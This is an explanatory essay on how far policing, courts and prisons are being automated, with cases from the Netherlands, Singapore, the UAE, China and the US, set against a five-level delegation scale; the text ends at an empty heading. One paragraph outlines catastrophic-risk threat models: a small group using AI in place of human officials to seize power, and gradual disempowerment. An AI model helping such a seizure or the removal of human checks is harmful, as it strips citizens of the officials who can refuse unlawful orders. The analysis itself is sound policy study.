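# Could governments hand policing, courts and prisons to AI systems? Plausibility, the path to full automation, and warning signs

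## What would it mean for AI to run the police, the courts or the prisons?

A state claims the sole right to use force within its territory, or to license others to use it. A shop guard, for example, may hold a thief only because the law lets him. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes argued for versions of this idea in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The German sociologist Max Weber gave it its best-known form in a 1919 lecture, where he described the state as the community that claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force. Within its borders, a state acts on this claim through its coercive functions (policing, judging and imprisoning), in which it can compel people by force.

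Governments have always needed people to exercise their monopoly on force. The constables, magistrates, bailiffs and warders they hired brought their own judgment to the job. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such workers street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide latitude in whom they help or punish. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) starts from Lipsky's observation that policy consists partly of these workers' daily decisions. A constable who lets a speeding driver off with a warning, for example, is making policy in a small way. This latitude allowed unfairness as well as leniency. Dutch student grant officials once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head turned down a student he had seen arriving by car.

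### Four steps and five levels

"AI runs the police" could describe anything from a number-plate reader to a robot that makes arrests, so it helps to divide the work of policing, courts and prisons into four steps. In each institution, a person or a machine detects a matter that calls for action, decides what to do about it, carries out the decision, and hears any appeal from the person affected.

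| | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Hear appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Patrols, cameras, calls from the public | Whether to warn, fine or arrest | Stopping, handcuffing, seizing goods | Complaints bodies, prosecutors, courts |
| Courts | Evidence and testimony | Bail, verdict, sentence | Orders, warrants, bailiffs | A higher court |
| Prisons | Watching for violence, drugs, illness, escape | Cell, privileges, punishment | Locking up, moving, searching, restraining | Grievance panels, inspectors, courts |

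The scheme draws on work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they separate four kinds of work that a machine can take over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and performing it) and argue that designers should decide the degree of automation for each one separately. For state force, the scheme combines the first two as detection and adds appeal as a separate step, because the person subject to the machine's decision may want to contest it.

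Parasuraman and colleagues also used a scale of ten levels. At the bottom a person does everything without help; at the top the computer acts alone and ignores the person. Five levels of delegation, meaning how much of a task people leave to the machine, are enough for police, courts and prisons:

1. The machine advises. It supplies a fact, a ranking or a score, and a person makes the decision.
2. The machine drafts. It prepares the whole decision, which takes effect only when a person approves it.
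3. The machine acts under supervision. It goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can step in.
4. The machine acts subject to human appeal. Nobody watches the individual case, and a person looks at it only if someone objects.
5. The machine acts with no human in the process.

The first two levels have what debates about automation call a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The third has a "human on the loop", meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Neither phrase applies to the fourth level, where a person gets involved only after the decision and only on request, although officials sometimes speak as if one of them did.

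A ladder like this misleads if people take it too literally. Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels in the 1970s, said in 2000 that readers had taken them more seriously than he expected. Critics object that a single scale assumes more automation always means less human control. A good search tool, for example, can leave a detective better informed without reducing their control. Each level also describes one step in a process, not a whole institution, so a police force may have cameras that work at level four and no automation in its cells.

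### A speeding fine in the Netherlands

Suppose a car passes a Dutch speed camera at 10 km/h over the limit in a built-up area. Until 1990, criminal law covered this offence. Bovens and Zouridis describe how a patrol officer pulled the driver over and, depending on the impression the driver made, might give only a telling-off. If the driver got a ticket and did not pay, a prosecutor weighed the case again, and then a judge did. If the driver still did not pay, usually not much happened.

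In 1990 the Dutch moved light traffic offences into administrative law, under a statute that most people call the Mulder Act. They also made the registered owner of a vehicle liable where nobody had identified the driver. De Wilde and Nauta (2025), in *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*, the first full evaluation of the act in 35 years, call this perhaps the most important change of all. It let a camera do the work of a traffic stop, since a camera can read a plate far more easily than it can establish who is at the wheel. The price is that the fine can go to the wrong person: the owner is not always the driver, as the Dutch road-safety institute points out in SWOV's *Which are the sanction types for traffic violations?*

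Machines now do most of the detecting for Dutch traffic fines. The authorities issued 7,913,692 Mulder fines in 2024, of which 94% were based on a number plate and 6% followed a roadside stop. The total fell from 2,592,939 in the first four months of 2024 to 2,288,788 in the same months of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Sharp decrease in number of entry ban violations* (2025). Police and prosecutors attributed the fall partly to cameras that were out of action for maintenance or replacement. The same bulletin reports the introduction of smart cameras that can spot a driver holding a phone, which requires them to interpret a picture and not just measure a speed.

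The sources disagree about who decides. Bovens and Zouridis wrote in 2002 that the collection agency, CJIB, turned camera files into fines with no human intervention, and a Dutch legal article, *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), listed plate-based traffic fines among the decisions that the government takes without direct human involvement. But De Wilde and Nauta, who had access to CJIB's working processes and interviewed its staff, report that enforcement officers at the agency manually review every camera photograph and decide whether it shows an offence. The computer then fills in the amount from a fixed table, here €90 plus €9 in costs. De Wilde and Nauta's account is the better evidence for present practice, and it puts the decision at level two, where the machine drafts and an officer signs.

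Before signing, the officer has to establish only that the offence took place. A criminal court would also ask whether the driver had a good reason or was to blame. About three quarters of all fines begin with an automatic detection, some 16,000 a day. Mistakes can get far through this process before anyone catches them. In 2024 a technical fault labelled many ordinary roads as "home zones", residential streets with a very low limit, and speeding fines in such zones rose to about 20,300, from 44 the year before. The authorities withdrew the faulty fines, but most of the letters had already gone out.

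Dutch judges have disagreed over how much the officer must do. In 2015 an appeal court objected to fines for uninsured vehicles that were generated by a daily comparison of registers, because it took the process to be fully automatic and saw too little room for special circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected this view in 2016, holding that an officer may issue a fine even if nobody has first looked for such circumstances.

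Drivers pay 83% of fines straight after the notice goes out. The rest rise automatically by half after the first deadline and then double, so a €90 fine becomes €135 and then €270. No official decides on these increases, the driver cannot appeal against them separately, and a judge may not rule on whether their size is reasonable, though CJIB or a judge can undo an increase that the system applied by mistake. This is the most automatic step in the process, and it uses a statute and a billing system without any AI.

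*De Wet Mulder is ontspoord en verdient een sociale herziening* ("The Mulder Act has gone off the rails and deserves a social revision"), an essay in a Dutch law journal, recalls that automatic punishment without a judge originally seemed tolerable only if the fines were small. But fines have risen by more than 220% since 1994, while consumer prices have risen by about 70%, and governments ordered some of the increases to fill budget gaps.

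People become involved again when the state has to take something from someone who will not hand it over. CJIB first tries the bank account. It also uses an algorithm to support collection by telephone, which is level one because, according to the agency's entry in the government's algorithm register, *Telephone collection Wahv*, a person always makes the assessment. Then a bailiff from a private firm goes to the door with a warrant. If that fails, the person can lose their driving licence, the police can seize their vehicle and, as a last resort, they can be detained, though CJIB has not used detention since 2022. CJIB eventually collects 93% of fines. CJIB staff told de Wilde and Nauta about a Polish worker who had not properly understood the agency's letters. The tow truck was already outside his home when the police met him and his family and found him willing to pay, and CJIB agreed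 to instalments instead. Bailiffs also see something of how the person lives and, after consulting CJIB, may set the warrant aside in favour of a payment plan.

Officially, humans decide appeals. A driver appeals first to a prosecutor and then to a judge, who normally hears the case only if the driver has paid a deposit. In 2023 drivers appealed against just over 6% of fines, and a third of those appeals ended with the fine cancelled. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a case, so this rate is a poor guide to how many uncontested fines were wrong. Appeals can also get little human attention. From August 2022 the prosecutors' central processing office, which was short of staff, stopped routinely holding hearings, even for people who asked for one, and the appeal court began to compensate drivers for this. AI has also begun to be used at this stage. *Justitia ex machina* reports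 on a system that its researchers helped a Dutch court develop to process traffic-fine appeals, and on how the system changed the court's decisions.

### Full automation, and two things that resemble it

A coercive function is fully automated when machines detect violations, decide what to do, carry out the decisions and hear appeals without needing any human's consent. Technicians may still service the machines, a minister may still write the rules, and a clerk may sit in front of a screen all day. The function is fully automated if the clerk's refusal would not stop the process, but not if an officer who has approved ten thousand photographs in a row can still reject the next one and have that decision stand.

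The Dutch speeding fine falls short of full automation because officers approve the photographs, prosecutors and judges hear the appeals, and bailiffs and police deal with people who refuse to pay. Letting software approve the photographs would be a small change in practice. Physical enforcement, such as towing a car, still takes people and looks like the hardest part to hand over. But some enforcement can be done remotely. A bank can take money directly from an account. The Netherlands is also developing a digital driving licence, and de Wilde and Nauta recommend that CJIB should be able to block it in the app, whereas today the driver has to send in a card.

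People sometimes mistake digital paperwork for full automation. Dutch police and prosecutors computerised their records from the end of the 1970s, but for about a decade people still judged each traffic case much as before. A court that accepts filings online has changed only how it receives documents. Estonia goes further by often paying parental benefits before anyone applies, as the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* describes, but the software that does this only grants a benefit and doesn't compel anyone to do anything.

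Many American courts use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, which takes nine factors about a defendant and predicts whether that person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The score may strongly influence the judge, but the judge still decides on bail, so this is level one. Such systems can be a step toward fuller automation, as they were at the Dutch student-grant office. Computers arrived there in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s, Bovens and Zouridis write, officials were still formally responsible for each grant but in practice "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law removed the officials' role, and after that a person looked at an application only if the student objected. This took the office from level one to level four in about twenty years. Bovens and Zouridis thought this path suited mass decisions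 under if-then rules, and left open whether policing in general would follow it.

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI care about this automation because the officials whom machines would replace are also a check on those above them. They can refuse an order, leak it, delay it or acquit a defendant. Without them, a small group might seize power using AI in place of the supporters it would otherwise need (an AI-enabled coup), or people might slowly lose influence over institutions that no longer depend on them (gradual disempowerment). The discretion those officials give up passes to other people. Bovens and Zouridis found it among the designers who turn statutes into decision trees, and Eduardo Albrecht, in The Global Observatory's *Political Machines*, sees a widening gap between the people who calibrate government systems and the people who live under their decisions. In the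 Dutch case, the prosecutors' processing office decides, in consultation with the police, when the speed cameras go on and off, and de Wilde and Nauta could find no clear legal basis for that power.

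## How much police and prison work can machines already do?

The Dutch speed camera does one narrow job, and the legislature changed the law to suit it. Most police and prison work has not been adapted for machines in this way, and they have taken it on unevenly. As of December 2026, they do a great deal of the watching and counting, a growing share of the paperwork and some of the patrolling. People still make arrests, carry out searches and deal with struggles in cells.

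The table gives the highest delegation level among the best-documented systems for each task, on the scale from one (the machine advises) to five (no human takes part).

| Task | Level in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces on camera | 1 | Check the match, stop the person |
| Predicting crime | 1 | Decide where to go and what to do there |
| Taking reports from the public | 2 | Investigate |
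| Writing summaries and case files | 2 | Interview, check, sign |
| Patrolling by drone, boat or robot | 3 | Watch remotely, deal with any trouble |
| Arresting | None | Everything |
| Counting prisoners | 3 | Find out why a count is wrong |
| Spotting fights and self-harm | 1 | Confirm the alarm, go to the cell |
| Predicting prisoners' behaviour | 1 | Choose programmes and restrictions |
| Patrolling a prison yard | 3 (trial) | Watch remotely, talk to prisoners |
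| Using force on a prisoner | None (remote control) | Decide, press the button, follow up |
| Searching cells, restraining people | None | Everything |

### Watching and paperwork

Singapore's police have installed more than 100,000 surveillance cameras, roughly one for every 60 residents, and plan to have over 200,000 by the mid-2030s. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in November that the cameras had helped solve 10,000 criminal cases since 2012, according to The Straits Times' *Home Team officers developed correctional programme for etomidate abusers* (2026). Officers would have solved some of those cases anyway, and cameras can help detectives without AI, so the number is a better measure of the network's reach than of the software's performance.

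Face recognition software can identify people in the footage. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2025) reports in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that police use it in cities including New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Detroit and San Diego, as do hundreds of other state and local agencies. In China, which analysts estimate has over half of the world's surveillance cameras, the authorities have installed it in hotels, residential buildings and karaoke bars. American police use it at level one, where the software offers a likely match and an officer decides whether to act. Officers have arrested the wrong person based on such matches. Tokson adds that the technology has been less accurate for people who are Black, East Asian, American Indian or female, which he attributes to disparities in the training data.

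Other software can flag behaviour, such as a car being in a shop's car park after closing time. Crime prediction is less directly tied to police action, since a forecast gives an officer only a place to drive to. PredPol, the best-known American product, marked small squares on a map where it predicted crime. The Los Angeles police, an early customer, stopped using it in 2020.

Generative AI has made the most progress in paperwork. In Singapore, people can report a crime to a chatbot at a kiosk, which asks for details that an investigator would otherwise have to call back for. The police put it in all seven divisional headquarters in October 2025 and in 21 more neighbourhood centres by April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *From Frontlines to Frontiers* (2026). For investigators, the force and HTX, the home affairs ministry's technology agency, are developing tools that summarise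 emergency calls and draft the statement of facts late in a case. Their Case Recommender shows where findings support or contradict each other and compares them with official frameworks, so it comes closer than the drafting tools to proposing an outcome. In the United States, the body-camera maker Axon sells a program that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio.

British forces are at a similar stage. A team at Police Scotland is working on a program that transcribes evidence, a model that helps planners deploy officers, and a tool that matches reported thefts with adverts on resale websites, according to Mint's *Why Britain's police forces are taking to AI*. Civil Service World's *Realising the opportunities of AI in justice, policing and security* (2026) reports on a discussion where senior officials were still asking how to get from isolated pilots to system-wide use.

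Tools at these low levels can still do damage. In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, partly because of a West Midlands Police report that cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United. That match never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted to MPs that the error had come from Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. Copilot did not make the decision, but neither the police nor the committee caught its error, which anyone could have found by checking a fixture list. The report also contained other claims about the fans, so the ban might have followed anyway.

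### Patrols with fewer people

Since May 2026, Singapore's police have flown patrols with SkyGuardian drones from eight pods around the island. The drones fly beyond their operators' sight, and a robotic arm in the pod can swap their equipment, which includes thermal cameras, searchlights and loudspeakers. At sea, the coast guard is trying out a crewless boat that steers, avoids collisions, anchors and berths by itself. Since March, it has replaced one crewed patrol twice a week. That is a small number, but police forces seldom identify specific human patrols that a machine has replaced.

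Police in Chula Vista, California, began flying drones to emergency calls in 2018, so that an officer knows before arriving whether a caller's "man with a gun" is holding a gun or a phone.

The Singapore force decides how closely to supervise a machine by how mature the technology is. Mature systems run autonomously, and one operator can watch several at once. Newer ones have what the force calls a human in the loop, meaning that officers make the critical decisions and can step in remotely. The number of machines per operator probably matters more than whether a system is called autonomous or human-in-the-loop. An operator with one drone can follow everything it films, but an operator with ten will mostly see what the software selects, and the arrangement starts to move from level three towards level four. The force's account sets no upper limit on machines per operator.

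Ground robots are used mostly to carry cameras. Singapore's patrol robots have all-round cameras on extendable masts. From 2027, the police will send them to more airport terminals and to some public transport hubs, with defibrillators and a video link for reaching an officer. New York tried a 400-pound, cone-shaped robot with 16 microphones in a subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months, though Tokson counts about a dozen other American departments that use the same model. He also lists police in New York, Los Angeles, Honolulu, Miami and Houston among the users of four-legged robots. New York's have an arm that can open doors.

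China's police robots interact more with the people they find. Some patrol public places, scan faces for wanted people and follow anyone they match until officers arrive. They start following without waiting for approval, which makes them level three if someone is watching. Others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. Tokson does not specify whether an officer triggers the net or how often police have used one outside demonstrations, and we would need both facts to judge how much these machines count as evidence of automated force.

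### One speed limit, 52 programs

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that machines can now handle some offences without people at any stage. With a red-light camera, for example, a sensor detects the car, software looks up the plate and the owner's address, and a machine prints and posts the ticket. In a footnote, they describe a version in which an official makes a cursory check to limit errors, which is close to what Dutch officers do with speeding photographs.

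Two years earlier, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had tested what happens when people turn a simple traffic law into code. A sensor in a car recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. The researchers asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program to count violations and issue tickets. All the programs used the same drive and speed limits. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that the results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

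For example, suppose a sensor takes one reading a second. A driver spends two minutes slightly over the limit, drops below it for a moment and then spends another minute over it. A program could treat each reading as an offence and issue 180 tickets. It could also issue two, one for each stretch, or one for the whole trip, or none because the driver was only slightly over. The programmers had to choose among such interpretations of the law with no legal training. Hills added to the problem, because the car went over the limit on slopes even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers then asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would accept if she could build in an exception for herself.

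The experiment shows how much discretion an agency gives programmers when it leaves the details to them. It is weaker evidence that a speed limit can't be coded, because a ministry could settle most of those details in advance, as the Dutch do with their fixed table of fines. The researchers drew a similar lesson and proposed a body to set standards for automated enforcement, and code that outsiders can inspect.

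Other laws are harder to automate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think programmers can easily turn a rule into code only if it spells out exactly what to do, and that people must still decide wherever the law calls for judgement. The programmers in the experiment wrote their rules by hand, but a current language model can apply a loosely worded rule without a programmer first spelling it out. Somebody still has to decide what happens to a driver who is 1 km/h over the limit, and if the model decides case by case, the choice may not be written down anywhere.

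Legislators have also written many rules on the assumption that officials would enforce them lightly. Van Doren's *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* reviews a study of Fresno, California, which rarely punished households for breaking its water-saving rules. When the city tried fining people automatically from smart-meter data, complaints multiplied and it dropped the automatic fines.

Hartzog and colleagues conclude that governments should conserve inefficiency, meaning that a force that automates one stage, such as detection, should deliberately keep human effort in the judging or the punishing. But less efficient enforcement could lead to more road injuries. Nearly 1.2 million people die in road crashes each year, and enforcement lowers speeds and injuries, according to *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026), which also finds that automated enforcement is still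 very rare in the United States. Human leniency also benefits some drivers more than others, since it depends on which officer pulls them over and that officer's mood. For speeding, a published tolerance that applies to everyone seems better. A legislature could not set a similar tolerance for offences that depend on intent or recklessness, because these are not measured by a number.

### Singapore's prison without guards

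Singapore has been trying to automate its prisons for a decade. In *Singapore wants a prison without guards*, a 2016 GovInsider interview, Soh Wai Wah, then the Commissioner of Prisons, said, "We envisage a future where we can run a prison without guards." He called the vision deliberately provocative and said he did not plan to cut staff; officers would stop patrolling and spend their time on rehabilitation. International Business Times' *Singapore to roll out 'prisons without guards' concept to beat manpower crunch* reported that the government adopted the idea as official strategy in April 2017, citing a shortage of staff.

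Counting prisoners was the first job that Singapore's prisons automated. Officers used to do it about three times a day, and each round took up to half an hour. Mothership's *Changi Prison has new tech able to detect fights in cells* (2018) describes a trial in which a camera in the cell scanned the inmates' faces, matched them to the prison's records and alerted an officer only if something did not match. A round then took ten minutes, which would save an officer up to an hour a day. Singapore's prisons now routinely count inmates this way. Counting is unusually well suited to automation because the prison already has a record of who should be in each cell and the inmates can't leave.

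Fights are harder to recognise. A system called AVATAR looks for fast, erratic movement in the cell footage and alerts the control centre, where an officer checks whether anything has happened. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Recognising Excellence (Part 1)* presents it as a way to catch violence and self-harm without constant screen-watching, alongside officers' regular patrols. Mothership reported false alarms during the trial, and a former inmate later told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the system alerted guards when people were only exercising in their cells. Hong Kong's prisons have bought similar software, and its maker found little data on such behaviour, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong start-up Wildfaces uses AI to spot potential suicide attempts*.

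Missing a fight is worse than raising a false alarm, which only makes an officer glance at a screen, and it is worse still once nobody is watching the other screens. Singapore's figures don't settle whether the system makes prisons safer. Assaults rose from 54.4 per 10,000 inmates in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025, with video analytics in use. The prison service attributes the rise to larger numbers of young offenders and remand prisoners, but better detection could also push up the recorded number. The Singapore Prison Service's *SPS and YRSG Annual Statistics Release for 2025* reports that nobody escaped that year and that the assault rate was still low compared with other countries' prisons.

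Replacing prisoner escorts has taken longer than Soh expected. He said in the interview that face recognition would soon make escorts inside the prison unnecessary, starting at the women's prison in 2017. Several years later, an official of the service wrote in Justice Trends' *Technology Implementation Case* that it was still exploring a system to let inmates walk unescorted. He reported more progress on drug tests for people serving the end of a sentence outside prison. The service had begun trials of unstaffed cubicles that register the person, check the sample and test it at any hour. He also notes that reoffending within two years has halved since the early 2000s, to 20.4%, but that improvement began long before the strategy.

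The prison service also scores each prisoner's risk of reoffending and uses the score to pick people for rehabilitation programmes. That is level one, like the bail scores in American courts.

In September 2026 the service showed reporters PROTECT, its first robot that can use force. It weighs 510 kg, stands 157 cm tall and can spray an irritant up to five metres. It drives along set routes by itself, steers around obstacles, raises an alarm if anyone tampers with it, and streams video and sound to a control centre. If a fight breaks out, an officer there can send the robot to the scene and give orders through its speaker. If the inmates do not obey, the officer can set off a loud acoustic device, a dazzling light or the spray. The Singapore Prison Service (2026) mentions rules of engagement for using these but does not publish them.

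The patrol is therefore at level three, and the use of force is not on the scale because the robot neither proposes nor decides to spray anyone. Some of the coverage made the robot sound more independent than it is. The Straits Times' *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* opens with a robot that will patrol and detect fights, but later quotes the service as saying that the robot cannot yet detect situations and act on them by itself. Its AI model only recognises humans, according to *三台监狱巡逻监管机器人下月起试用 可远程喷刺激性喷雾应对冲突* in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. In the press demonstration, a person controlled the robot as it drove through a plastic chair and sprayed water at two officers pretending to fight.

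The service began trials of three of the robots in October, one in each of three prisons that it has not named. They work only while prisoners are out in the yard. The trial lasts until January 2027, and the service will then decide whether to use more, so there were no results by early December. Berita Harian's *Tiga robot mula buat rondaan di penjara dari Okt dalam fasa percubaan* (2026) quotes a project engineer as saying that the team had no comparable system to use as a reference. There is little experience from elsewhere to suggest how prisoners will react.

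The parts of a more automatic system already exist in the same prisons. AVATAR can detect a fight, PROTECT can drive to one, and an officer can release its spray by remote control. Connecting them would mostly require new software and new rules of engagement. It would be a bad idea at present accuracy, because AVATAR sometimes mistakes exercise for violence and the connected system would spray people who were only exercising. AVATAR's false alarms are harmless now because an officer controls the spray, and the prison service says that officers will stay at the centre of its decisions.

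Abu Dhabi has described its aims more boldly. Its Judicial Department has approved AI projects for its prisons that include smart security, systems to detect and predict inmates' behaviour, and a system that passes inmates' requests directly to the courts. The department's undersecretary said the tools would accomplish tasks "with minimal human intervention" (Al Hammadi, *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department adopts AI-driven projects for correctional centres*). The announcement does not specify what the software will decide or who will check it, so none of the projects can be given a level yet. Forwarding requests would only be digital paperwork, but a system that acted on a prediction, for example by moving a prisoner to another cell, would be close to imposing a punishment.

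### Arrest, restraint and the state of robotics

Most of the systems that work well rely on people cooperating, and they run into trouble when someone refuses. Drivers pay their fines, travellers walk up to the automated gates at Singapore's border, and people on drug supervision give a sample in the cubicle.

To make an arrest, an officer has to get close to a person who may be frightened, drunk or armed, take hold of both arms without breaking one, search their pockets, get them into a car and notice if they stop breathing properly. Police robots can already do some of the cruder parts. Tokson points out that robots withstand blows and gunshots better than people do and have no fear. A net or a jet of irritant will stop many people, but someone still has to untangle a netted person to take them into custody, and that requires careful handling. The law on robots and force would also be an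 obstacle in many countries.

Singapore is spending S$100 million on a centre to develop humanoid robots for the police, prisons and other home affairs agencies, which it calls the Home Team. The original plan, in May 2025, was for the robots to start work under remote control by mid-2027 and to act autonomously from 2029, with humans supervising and stepping in only when necessary (The Straits Times, *Home Team humanoid robots to be deployed by mid-2027*). When the centre opened on 30 September 2026, the start date had moved to 2028. Edwin Tong, the minister who opened it, said the aim was to support officers, not replace them. Sun (2026), in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, gives no new date for autonomy. If the gap between the two stages stays the same, autonomy would come in 2030 or later.

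The police and prison jobs on the list are collecting evidence after an explosion, searching cells and checking prison yards. None requires a robot to take hold of a person. HTX showed four unfinished prototypes at the opening. The police prototype was remote-controlled and can kneel to pick up bomb fragments, and the prison prototype had a dexterous hand with touch sensors for finding contraband, according to VietNamNet's *Robot hình người tham gia rà phá bom mìn*.

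HTX chose a human shape because prisons, stairs and tools are built for human bodies. Correio do Estado's *Policiais robôs já são realidade em Singapura* explains why working in these places is still difficult for robots. Opening a door, crossing a room, crouching and picking something up may each be fairly simple, but a robot has to do them in sequence in a place that keeps changing. The next door may have a different handle, the steps may be a different height, and the object may be half hidden. Arresting someone is harder still, because the person moves to thwart whatever the robot is doing.

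Elsewhere in Singapore, robots do well in buildings that suit them. In a staged demonstration in the new Punggol Digital District, a cleaning robot got a signal about spilled coffee, took the lift to the eighth floor and cleaned it up with no human help, according to AFP's *Robots Roam Singapore's Urban AI Testing Ground* (2026). An official quoted in the article said robots can roam freely there because the estate was designed for it. In the same month, a minister of state, Tan Kiat How, called AI in physical machines "nascent" and said some uses might not be ready for deployment, according to CNA's *Robots that clean toilets, deliver pastries*.

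A prison is closer to Punggol than to a city street. The government owns the building and can standardise the doors, and HTX is already looking at automated transport for food and goods inside prison compounds, according to its *Revolutionising Home Team operations on all fronts*. Walls and locks mostly keep prisoners in, and staff can operate many locks from a control room. A government could therefore run a quiet prison wing with very few officers well before it had a robot that could make an arrest. It would still need officers to go in when a prisoner refuses to leave a cell, attacks a cellmate or tries to hang himself. They need to arrive within a minute or two and use their hands. The most that HTX has shown for prison cells so far is a prototype that searches them for contraband.

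## Could an AI system decide court cases?

Courts work mostly with text, so automating them would not require robots that can physically restrain people. A judge reads filings, listens to people and writes an order, and language models can already write opinions that are hard to tell from a judge's, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* But courts still use AI mainly to summarise, recommend and draft, and the best-documented orders they issue without human involvement depend on a simple fact, such as whether a payment has arrived.

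### What courts let machines do now

Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department, which also plans the predictive systems for prisons, has gone further than most. When someone pays a fine, its software immediately lifts the search notice and cancels the travel ban and arrest warrant "without human intervention", according to Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026). Because nobody approves the orders individually, they are at level four if the people concerned can complain to a human, and at level five if they can't.

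These orders are easy to automate because the system only has to check whether the money has arrived, and the order always lifts a restriction on someone. Automation probably prevents more harm than it causes, since a warrant cancelled by mistake lets a person who still owes money board a plane, while a clerk who takes a week to update the file may leave someone who has already paid to be arrested.

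The department has also automated all requests to open enforcement files in tenancy cases, which is how a court starts to collect from a tenant or a landlord. The software may be checking only that each request is based on a valid judgment or contract. Even so, a tenant with a good reason for not paying might reach a human only after enforcement had begun.

Judging is at level two. Abu Dhabi announced its Judicial AI Platform on 28 July 2026, which the law firm HSF Kramer gives as the launch date, but the first phase began on 28 September, according to WAM's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026). It includes a "Judicial Assistant" that analyses certain types of criminal case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, which the recipient is free to reject. The department plans to complete the platform over 18 months and connect it to the civil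 courts. The assistant serves both prosecutors and judges, so if it misreads some type of evidence, a prosecutor may bring a weak case and the judge may then get a draft with the same mistake.

The federal justice ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is preparing a similar system for its own courts. Five AI agents work in sequence on a case file, and the last one drafts a judgment that the judge must review and approve, according to Gulf News' *UAE Ministry of Justice leads shift towards agentic AI* (2026). The ministry says the system cuts the time needed to read and summarise a file from as much as 18 working days to two hours, according to Gulf News' *UAE Justice Ministry to launch AI platform to cut case processing time*. Those files can run to thousands of pages. A judge who relies on the summary will know the case mainly through the software, and will notice an omission only by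 going back to the pages the summary was meant to replace.

China's "smart courts" programme is older and larger. One tool, the 206 System, analyses the facts of criminal cases, checks evidence against a standard and proposes a sentencing range. According to HSF Kramer, the Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI would be fully part of the judicial process by 2030, though the same policy leaves rulings to judges. China's use of AI in its courts is mostly level one. Despite its ambitions in prisons, Singapore doesn't use AI to decide cases or predict their outcomes, but its small claims tribunals use generative AI to translate documents.

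About six civil judges in Los Angeles County started using an AI drafting tool in February 2026. The software, made by the start-up Learned Hand, summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, partly from samples of the judge's own writing. A tentative ruling tells the parties how the judge is inclined to decide, usually before the lawyers argue the point. The contract costs roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that the judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it, which suggests that they are using the tool on real cases. But a court spokesperson told the news organisation CalMatters that the tests use only motions that judges have already decided, though the contract also allows the tool to be used on live motions.

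The contract also includes a roadmap for extending the tool to the criminal, family and probate divisions. In criminal cases, the tool could work on motions to suppress, which determine what evidence the prosecution may use at trial, and on requests for relief after a conviction. Two judges told colleagues at a lunch that it might one day draft tentative decisions on petitions from prisoners who say that racial bias affected their conviction or sentence. The court's chief executive denied any plan to use the tool this way, though a spokesperson confirmed that the contract would permit it.

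*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "simulated judgments" for this arrangement, in which the model helps to write the opinion while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. Some of it happens without any official programme. In a Northwestern University survey of 112 American judges, 60% had used at least one AI tool and just over 22% used one weekly or daily, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). In 2025 two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, had to explain to the Senate how AI errors got into their opinions. One wrote that the text was "a draft that should have never been docketed", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors. Interim guidance for the federal courts warns against delegating decisions to AI, but the courts' administrative office does not systematically track such incidents.

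Private arbitration may adopt automated decisions before the courts do. In arbitration, two parties agree, often in the small print of a contract, to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association and is developing an AI arbitrator there. In late 2025, the association opened the AI arbitrator to construction disputes argued entirely on paper. A human arbitrator reviews and signs the award, so this too is level two. Courts can enforce an arbitration award much as they would a judgment, so the state can still use force to carry out the decision.

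In one American case, a party asked a court to throw out an award, alleging that the arbitrator had relied on AI when the contract promised a neutral human. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reprints the argument, which compares relying on AI to handing the case to a person nobody had appointed. The court disposed of the case on procedural grounds, so it is still an open question whether an arbitrator's reliance on AI can invalidate an award.

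Estonia does not have a robot judge, although many articles say it does. *Wired* reported in March 2019 that the justice ministry had asked for an AI judge to handle claims under €7,000. In 2022 the ministry denied that any such project had existed. It was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, such as the payment order, which a creditor can get when the debtor doesn't object. An automatic payment order would be a court decision at level four, since an objection brings in a human, but the system would never have to weigh a dispute. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French article about a newer experiment, still repeats the robot judge story as fact.

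### Judges and models on the same cases

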